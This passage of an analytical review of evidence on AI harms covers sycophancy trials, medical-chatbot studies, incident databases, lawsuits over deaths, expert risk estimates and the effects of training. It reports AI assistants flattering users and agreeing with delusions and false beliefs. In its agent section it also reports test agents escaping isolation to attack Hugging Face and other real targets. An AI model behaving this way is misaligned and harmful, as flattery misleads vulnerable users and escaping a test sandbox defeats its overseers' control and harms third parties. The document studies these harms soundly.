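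The human standard is also disputed. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the comparison. In a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), he points out that people flatter each other too. He adds that popular online comments may not reflect how people behave in person. Cheng and colleagues reply that people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, so no single human standard fits all of its roles. They compared AI with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel because people often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers.

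Both sides are partly right, because the right comparison depends on whom the assistant replaces. Someone who would otherwise have asked an online forum loses a fairly blunt opinion, but a person who would have called their best friend might have heard that they were right anyway. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether AI flatters people more than their friends do.

### Three weeks of flattery

The effect of one conversation could wear off quickly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of repeated use with 1,364 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where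 uncritical approval could do damage, so the results may overstate the effect of flattery in an average conversation.

They made the neutral version by removing approving language from its replies in a second step. Comparing it with the flattering version comes closer to isolating flattery than Cheng and colleagues' comparison did. The table gives the difference in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people normally vary.

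| Outcome after flattering rather than neutral AI | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
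| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

Satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale with the flattering version and 5.70 with the neutral one. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the flattery group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. Three of the four main outcomes the researchers chose in advance showed no clear change. The lower satisfaction was an exploratory result, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

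In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a flattering AI blamed the other person in a quarrel no more than those who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. Disapproval may therefore explain part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, although the questions in the two studies differed.

Small effects can matter in a large population. Suppose 5% of people are so unhappy with their social lives that they need help, and flattery lowers everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, that share would rise to 7.4%, or 2.4 million more people among 100 million users. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point about scale and found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI. If that finding holds up, Rose's argument for helping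 whole populations would apply. But the calculation assumes that the effect lasts and is the same for everyone, and a three-week trial can't establish either.

These comparisons show the effect of flattery, not of having an assistant. A lonely person with a flattering assistant may be worse off than one with a neutral assistant but better off than one with nobody to talk to. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed Reddit discussions and found that many users considered ChatGPT's flattery merely irritating, while some people dealing with trauma or isolation sought it out for emotional support. Others described the flattery as addictive, so users' desire for it doesn't show that it is good for them.

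It is also uncertain how well these results apply to current models. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues took place in 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including several newer ones. They asked each model whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, were good or bad, and kept the questions it answered consistently. Then they asked again, with the user preferring the opposite answer but giving no argument for it.

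The models reversed their verdicts between 5% and 56% of the time, and more capable models did so less often. None of the eight commercial models exceeded 17.5%. Newer models did not always do better. The reported averages imply that the three newest GPT models in the test reversed their verdicts at least 11% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the older GPT-4.1-mini.

A reversal can be reasonable, since whether living alone is good depends partly on whether the person likes it. The test also measures only a narrow kind of flattery. It suggests that recent commercial models often hold their position, but it doesn't show how people would react to them in a quarrel.

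### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Medical advice is a clearer test, because doctors can agree on the right answer in advance. It is also a common use. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

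In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to list the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

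When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right action 56.3% of the time, but people using the same models did much worse.

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
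| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Much of the loss occurred because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing their symptoms, and got narrow answers. Command R+ did worst when tested alone on complete cases but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with users, so performance on complete cases is a poor guide to how well a model gets information from users.

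The second loss came between the conversation and the final answer. A model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Some of the models' advice was also dangerous. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

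According to the paper's summary, participants with AI did no better than the control group, but the detailed results are less favorable to AI. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users. If a third of the AI users' answers contained one, about 47% of the control group's answers would have. The groups did not differ significantly on what to do next, which matters more for a patient's safety than naming the condition. For example, someone with a brain hemorrhage who calls an ambulance has made the right decision even without knowing what is wrong.

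The difference was not statistically significant, but with 600 answers in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real gap of a few percentage points in either direction. On their project's web page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off" using online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for identifying conditions, but it doesn't show that AI made people choose worse actions.

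It also doesn't show that people were worse off than they would have been with no source of information, because the control group could search the internet. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, searching can highlight severe or unlikely conditions and make people more anxious. People who can't easily search or reach a doctor might still benefit from a chatbot that does no better than Google.

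### Newer models and real patients

All three models in that trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy." The best response is a targeted question with brief safety advice, but a chatbot may bury that question in a long mix of home remedies and emergency warnings. Learning to ask first could help a model, even with no added medical knowledge, prevent some of the losses that Bean and colleagues found.

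Tests without people can't establish how much newer models would help. *Bean and colleagues* also ran their experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results only weakly tracked the human ones. Medical exam questions were no more reliable, since scores above 80% sometimes went with human results below 20%. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), also a study without human participants, argues that a test's format affects how often chatbots appear to misjudge the urgency of a case. Low scores can therefore mislead too, and researchers would need to repeat the trial with people to learn whether newer models have closed the gap.

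People who only pretend to be ill may also behave differently from patients, who care more about the answer and know more about their own history. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter therefore leaves such trials out of his survey of the evidence. He found little other evidence. In one trial he describes, 100 patients used a Google system to prepare for an appointment while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a session, but in three cases they corrected a minor error or gave the patient extra safety information.

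The trial is reassuring about frequent serious errors, but it included only 100 patients, so it provides little evidence about rare ones. The physicians' supervision may also have prevented harm that someone alone at home would have suffered.

Reiter also describes a Danish study of psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025. It found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for example by strengthening delusions or mania, among fewer than 0.1% of the psychiatric service's patients. The true number could be higher, because clinicians record only what they notice or what patients tell them, or lower, if some of those patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

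Reiter concludes that chatbots are usually safe but sometimes harm people, particularly their mental health. He also thinks people who switch from TikTok to a chatbot for health advice are probably safer, since anyone can post false information on social media. That is plausible, but the studies he describes did not test it.

### Wrong answers and misplaced trust

HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports an audit of chatbots from February 2025, in which experts judged 49.6% of the answers to be problematic. The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common, including vaccines and stem cells, so the result does not mean that half of the answers to ordinary health questions are bad.

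Another experiment used incomplete questions like those a patient might ask. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that both experts and laypeople considered only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers correct. The paper notes that the experiment did not measure how often anyone received a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment. A wrong answer harms someone only if they believe it, act on it and end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

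There is little direct evidence on those later steps. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on whether people follow chatbot advice relies largely on what people say they would do. In some experiments, people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. If they act that way, fewer chatbot errors will cause harm, but people will also miss some good advice.

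Overreliance is easier to measure when researchers record a person's answer before and after the AI gives its own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which 46 physicians gave 736 answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% without help to 82.6% with a language model. They changed wrong answers to right ones nearly five times as often as they did the reverse.

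Those figures imply that the physicians corrected about 109 wrong answers and changed about 22 right answers to wrong ones. To keep the corrections and avoid the new errors, they would have had to trust the model only when it was right. A count of AI-induced mistakes would include only the 22 and make the model look harmful, while average accuracy shows only the net gain. The model would do more harm than good, despite the higher accuracy, if each new error did more than five times as much damage as a typical correction prevented.

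Medical students gained even more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical training may help people give a model the right information and judge its suggestions, which would explain why the laypeople in the British trial benefited so much less. But the trials differed in many other ways, including the cases and the models.

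Higher accuracy with an assistant doesn't rule out a loss of skill. A student who gets the right diagnosis from a model may learn from it, or may never learn to make the diagnosis alone. To find out, researchers would have to take the assistant away after several months and compare the students with others who had trained without it. A loss of skill would do the most damage when the assistant failed or was unavailable. If the assistant were nearly always available and accurate, patients might still be better off overall.

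### What a study of net harm would need

A study of net harm needs to count improvements as well as injuries, and compare both with a realistic alternative. For a government considering a ban on medical chatbots, the alternative is whatever patients would use instead. A developer that will offer a chatbot anyway needs to know how much harm a better version would prevent. Even a chatbot that is much better than nothing could cause thousands of injuries that a better version would prevent.

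The study would also need to follow real users of current models for long enough to see whether they made up with a friend, got treatment in time or lost a job. Questionnaires can help explain such outcomes but can't replace tracking them.

The greatest difficulty is size. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups as

n = 16 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference the study is looking for. A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If the difference is 0.2 standard deviations, like the fall in social satisfaction, 400 people per group are enough.

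Suppose that an assistant sends one extra user in 10,000 to hospital each year, and that 5% of people go anyway. To detect this increase, the trial would need about 76 million people in each group. If it counted only admissions due to medication errors, and these normally affected one person in 1,000, it would still need about 1.7 million per group. Trials of ordinary use will therefore mostly find mild effects that many people share, whether or not such effects make up most of the harm.

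A developer could run a larger study than any university could by randomly giving half of its users a less flattering version of its model and, with their consent, linking the results to their medical records. This would estimate how much harm the change could prevent, but not the effect of having no assistant. It would also miss harm to people outside the study. When flattery discourages a user from apologizing, part of the harm falls on a partner or friend who may never use AI. Researchers could measure that harm by following whole households, or by giving everyone in some towns one version and everyone in other towns the other.

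## What incident records and expert judgment show about severe failures

Trials would have to be enormous to detect the most severe harms, so the evidence comes from other sources. Incident databases and court cases document past harm, and surveys collect experts' estimates of possible future harm. None of these sources provides a representative sample, and their gaps do not all bias the evidence toward the same side of the dispute.

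### How a harm gets into a database

The AI Incident Database depends heavily on journalism, though according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) it also takes reports from academic literature and government investigations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also finds its incidents in news articles.

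*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, which owns Google. This doesn't mean OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, because widely used products have more chances to fail and, according to the paper, incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

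*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route from a harm to a database entry as a funnel. Somebody has to recognize that AI was involved in the harm, and the news has to reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. The biases at these stages multiply.

As an invented example, suppose a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral has a 90% chance of passing each of the four stages, while a user's slow loss of confidence in their own judgment has a 30% chance at each. The viral reply would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of reaching the database, and the loss of confidence about a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴). Even if the two happened equally often, the database would contain about 81 viral replies for every loss of confidence.

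*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, suggests that dependency and subtle persuasion are undercounted in this way. Every case comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account.

Incident counts can also understate repeated harms. The AI Incident Database labels an event a variant if its causes and harms resemble those of an incident it already contains. This suits an engineer who wants a list of things that can go wrong. But if a thousand people follow the same bad advice about a drug, a list of distinct failures may show one entry and some variants, while a thousand unrelated, rare failures would show a thousand entries. The children's study can overcount instead, since different databases may record related events separately.

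These biases favor striking events, but the records can still miss cases relevant to the rare disasters that worry people most. The classification framework rates terrorism-related cases as only moderately likely to be included, because governments may suppress them for national security reasons. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that news stories favor novelty, emotion and measurable harm such as death. They are therefore likely to miss technical incidents in which an AI system covertly pursued its own goal and nobody was hurt. Someone worried about a future catastrophe would want to know about those near misses.

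Trends in incident counts are no easier to interpret. When AI gets more public attention, people report more incidents, even if the systems are no more dangerous. But as AI becomes routine, each incident may attract less coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to measure AI risk for insurers, suggests that this growing under-reporting is probably much the larger effect. If so, harms could be rising even while the number of reported incidents stays flat.

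A database can therefore show that a kind of harm is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not what share of all harm it makes up. Developers have much fuller data about their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyze reports that companies keep private. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. That should reduce the dependence on journalists, but only for harms that are serious enough to qualify and that somebody recognizes.

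### Deaths and the lawsuits over them

The most serious recorded chatbot cases are deaths, many of which have led to lawsuits against OpenAI. The court documents are more detailed than a news report, but they start from one side's account.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide in April 2025. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that his parents' lawsuit claims ChatGPT drew him deeper into despair when a trusted person might have urged him to get help. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company says Raine broke its terms of service and had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, years before he used it. The company also says he described asking people around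 him for help and being ignored. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Soelberg's estate is also suing, and in April 2026 a federal judge allowed its case to continue alongside hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. The judge noted that the two deaths raise partly separate questions, because a chatbot could encourage a person to harm himself without encouraging him to harm somebody else.

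Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family says he had no history of mental illness, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). For nearly three years he had asked ChatGPT about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he started reading the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked whether Stoicism was a cult. The family alleges that over the next three months, ChatGPT led him toward nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They also say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life and it alerted nobody.

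Other cases began with questions about health. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) describes a complaint by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who say she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. In a case covered by Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that bad medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. These complaints resemble the imagined painkiller error, though people ask about reducing an epilepsy drug much less often than about ordinary painkillers.

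Other lawsuits concern attacks on third parties. Families of those killed and injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 are suing OpenAI for negligence. They say the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). If that is right, the software detected a rare and dangerous user and the failure came afterward, when people decided what to do about her, so better answers to ordinary questions would not have prevented it.

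None of these disputes had clearly established cause by the end of 2026. In November, OpenAI argued in court in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn about violent threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The same month, it asked a Florida court to dismiss claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in San Francisco who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. A local report, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), puts the number of coordinated lawsuits there at 33.

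No one disputes the deaths, or that Raine and Soelberg had talked to ChatGPT at length about what troubled them. The dispute is over whether they would have lived without it. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make that harder to know, but they do not settle the question in OpenAI's favor, because a person who is already at risk may be the easiest to push further.

Even if every family won its lawsuit, the verdicts wouldn't show how many deaths chatbots cause overall. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year and ChatGPT has 800 million users. About 80,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would have used it shortly before. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 800 deaths a year. A list of 33 lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk, and it leaves out people whom a chatbot persuaded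 to see a doctor, since they have no reason to sue.

The cases are more informative about how grave harm begins. Fortune (2025) reported on seven lawsuits that two legal groups filed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The groups accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. They say the users in these cases first came to ChatGPT for things like schoolwork, recipes and spiritual guidance, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. This fits the view that grave harm is rare but grows out of ordinary conversations. However, nearly everyone starts with ordinary requests, so we would expect the same pattern if chatbots had no effect. Later messages would be stronger evidence if they showed a chatbot agreeing with a delusion or making a plan for suicide seem reasonable.

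### Agents that attacked real targets

The agent cases are different because the people running the systems had not asked for the harm, and no vulnerable user was involved. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The test was supposed to keep the agents isolated, but METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 had joined in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

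California has sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the Lithuanian news report *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (tv3.lt), Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack only one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had worked openly to understand and correct the behavior, and that every major AI laboratory has this problem.

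He has some support for the last point, though a problem is no smaller because many companies share it. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In one case, software from a model ran on 15 systems. Several nonprofits suing five AI companies also describe models that escaped their test environments and attacked government websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

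The known consequences of these break-ins are far less serious than the deaths in the chatbot cases. The break-ins matter to the dispute mainly as evidence about what more capable agents might do with more access. The 700 agents were 58% of those in the test, but that share may be misleading as a failure rate. The agents were exchanging messages, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. If they all followed a few leaders, the test is closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones. It would then show that an attack can spread quickly among agents but give little evidence of how often one starts.

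Bonta's figure of 80 incidents has a similar gap, because it does not include the number of tests in which nothing went wrong. If there were 80 incidents in 1,000 comparable tests, the failure rate would be 8%, but in a million tests it would be 0.008%.

The table sorts the main cases by what was rare about them. For the chatbot cases, it follows the plaintiffs' accounts.

| Case | Situation | What was rare |
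|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Schoolwork, then suicidal thoughts | The outcome, and to a lesser degree the user's state |
| Mathias Habib | Homework, hobbies and philosophy | The outcome |
| Woman with epilepsy | Advice on reducing medication | The particular request and the outcome |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Long conversations about his delusions | The user's state and the outcome |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Conversations that the company flagged for violence | The user's intentions and the outcome |
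| Hugging Face attack | Agents in a test of hacking ability | The situation, although most agents in the test took part |

Only the last two clearly involve something few users would ever do. Even attacks like the one on Hugging Face may not stay rare. Almost nobody uses an assistant to test how well it can hack, but more and more people let agents work on their own for long periods. OpenAI began rolling out a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT around the start of October 2026, according to a photo caption in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). If the behavior depends on the hacking test, it should remain rare, but if it depends on giving many capable agents a difficult goal and letting them communicate, ordinary business use could produce the same conditions every day.

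### What 272 experts expected

Incident records cannot include disasters that have not happened, so researchers also ask experts to estimate them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

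The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and the experts rated the severity of only those they knew well. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

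The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The table shows the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
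| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

False information includes errors that a system spreads by accident, which makes it one of the closest matches to everyday harm in the study. It ranks among the five most severe risks, and its average severity is only 0.05 points below that of dangerous capabilities. (Deliberate propaganda has a category of its own.)

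Overreliance ranked lower, at 20th by severity, but it came eighth among the risks that most worried the experts when every expert could choose three from the full list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked risks that were easy to call to mind outside their own field, or given weight to concerns that the severity scale did not capture well. The scale has ten categories of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy, but none for loneliness, loss of skill or emotional dependence. An expert who thought these were the main harms of overreliance would have found it hard to give the risk a high severity score.

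The experts also estimated the risks in a future with practical, cost-effective measures against them. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but no risk, including overreliance, fell below 5%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and three of them were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. These three spread through a whole economy and do not depend on a single unusual request, so the experts evidently thought common, gradual harms could be severe.

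The 18 risks overlap, so one cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition at once. Treating the risks as independent would ignore this overlap. If each had exactly a 10% chance, that calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall probability and warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

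### What the experts were rating

These results are hard to use in the dispute over whether AI harms concentrate in rare situations or everyday use, because the study counts losses of $100 billion over five years as a catastrophe. That is $20 billion a year, or about $2.50 per person worldwide, so many small losses could add up to a catastrophe without a single dramatic event. At least one expert reasoned this way, doubting that anyone could keep the damage from AI misinformation below $100 billion in five years, but started from the cost of scams, which the study treats as a separate category. Another expert thought that more misinformation could do only limited harm because people already believe so much that is false.

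A 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information could refer to a global breakdown or to a large financial loss that nobody notices, so people who worry about rare disasters and people who worry about everyday errors could both cite this estimate.

The levels of harm also match casualties to dollars inconsistently. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent, and the differences can be large. At the bottom of the catastrophic level, a million deaths correspond to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. At the top of the severe level, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 per death, and at the top of the substantial level, 99 casualties correspond to $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. An expert who thought in dollars could therefore give a very different rating from one who thought in lives. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because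 it falls into a gap between severe and catastrophic.

Average severity is also misleading because it treats each step on the scale as equally large, even though the top financial level starts at ten times the upper limit of the level below. Dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of losses above $100 billion, which contributes at least $21.5 billion to the expected loss. The remaining 78.5% of the probability falls on levels that end at $10 billion, so it contributes at most $7.9 billion. Catastrophic losses therefore account for at least 73% of the expected loss. The same calculation for false information gives at least 59%.

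If the experts are right and we count only money, most of the expected harm even from false information comes from its worst outcomes. This supports the claim that severity is heavy-tailed, but it doesn't show that the worst outcomes start in rare situations, because the study covered kinds of risk, not the requests behind them. The "dangerous capabilities" category is especially broad, since it includes misuse, accidents and AI systems that act against their makers' intentions.

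The probabilities are averages, which can hide deep disagreement. The average for false information would still be 12.8% if half the experts had said 1% and the other half 24.6%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, particularly for risks with no historical record. The group of experts also varied from risk to risk, so differences between risks may partly reflect who rated them. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly.

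People who specialize in a risk may also be unusually worried about it. Earlier research found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a far worse event, such as 800 million deaths, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, so their estimates are not directly comparable with those of Saeri and colleagues. Saeri and colleagues say that their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten. If their estimates were ten times too high, the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would fall to about 2% and the 12.8% for false information to 1.3%.

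## Whether improving common behavior also improves rare behavior

If the same training reduced harm in both everyday use and rare situations, developers would have less need to know how harm divides between the two. For example, an assistant may agree with one man that his family has treated him badly, and with another that his neighbors are spying on him. If both replies come from the same habit of agreeing, training the assistant to disagree more in ordinary conversations should also protect the second man. If they have separate causes, the developer has to work on each.

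In the invented service described earlier, ordinary errors made up 27.8% of expected harm. Halving them would remove about 14% of the total if nothing else changed, but 50% if serious harms and catastrophes also became half as likely. Most of the evidence on whether a change in one kind of behavior spreads to another comes from training that made a model worse, either by accident or as an experiment.

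### How thumbs-up ratings changed GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use customer feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

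A small change in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to change which answer training favors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 9 for quality and 5 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 40% of the reward and quality the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 7.2. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 7.0, and training starts to favor flattery wherever the model faces a similar choice.

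The new signal came from users in general, but the behavior it produced was most dangerous for a few of them. The model flattered people, fueled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI said this raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum.

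This is good evidence that a general change in training can alter replies in sensitive conversations. But OpenAI did not publish how often the model responded badly to vulnerable users before and after the update, so the size of the effect is unknown. The repair also does not show that training against everyday flattery protects people in a crisis. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and then restored the previous model. Restoring it reversed every effect of the update at once, whether or not those effects had a common cause.

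### Warmer answers and more mistakes

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that shows more clearly what a change in tone can do. The researchers fine-tuned five language models, which means they trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples. To make the examples, they took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports a training set of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages.

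The researchers then asked the original and warmer models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by more when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
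|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| Any emotion | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who felt down asked whether the Earth was flat and added that they thought it was. The original model corrected them, but the warm one sympathized and agreed. (The paper's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tasks.)

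Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Warmth itself therefore probably caused most of the damage, though warm and cold replies may differ in other ways too. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

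The increase in wrong answers was 60% larger when the user sounded sad, so the effect carried over from common conversations to a more vulnerable group of users. Most of the extra wrong answers could still go to other users. If 1% of questions came from sad users, they would receive only about 1.6% of the extra wrong answers.

The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who tested only refusals would have missed the loss of accuracy. Likewise, a developer who made a model more accurate could not assume it had also become better at refusing to help someone commit a poisoning.

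### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

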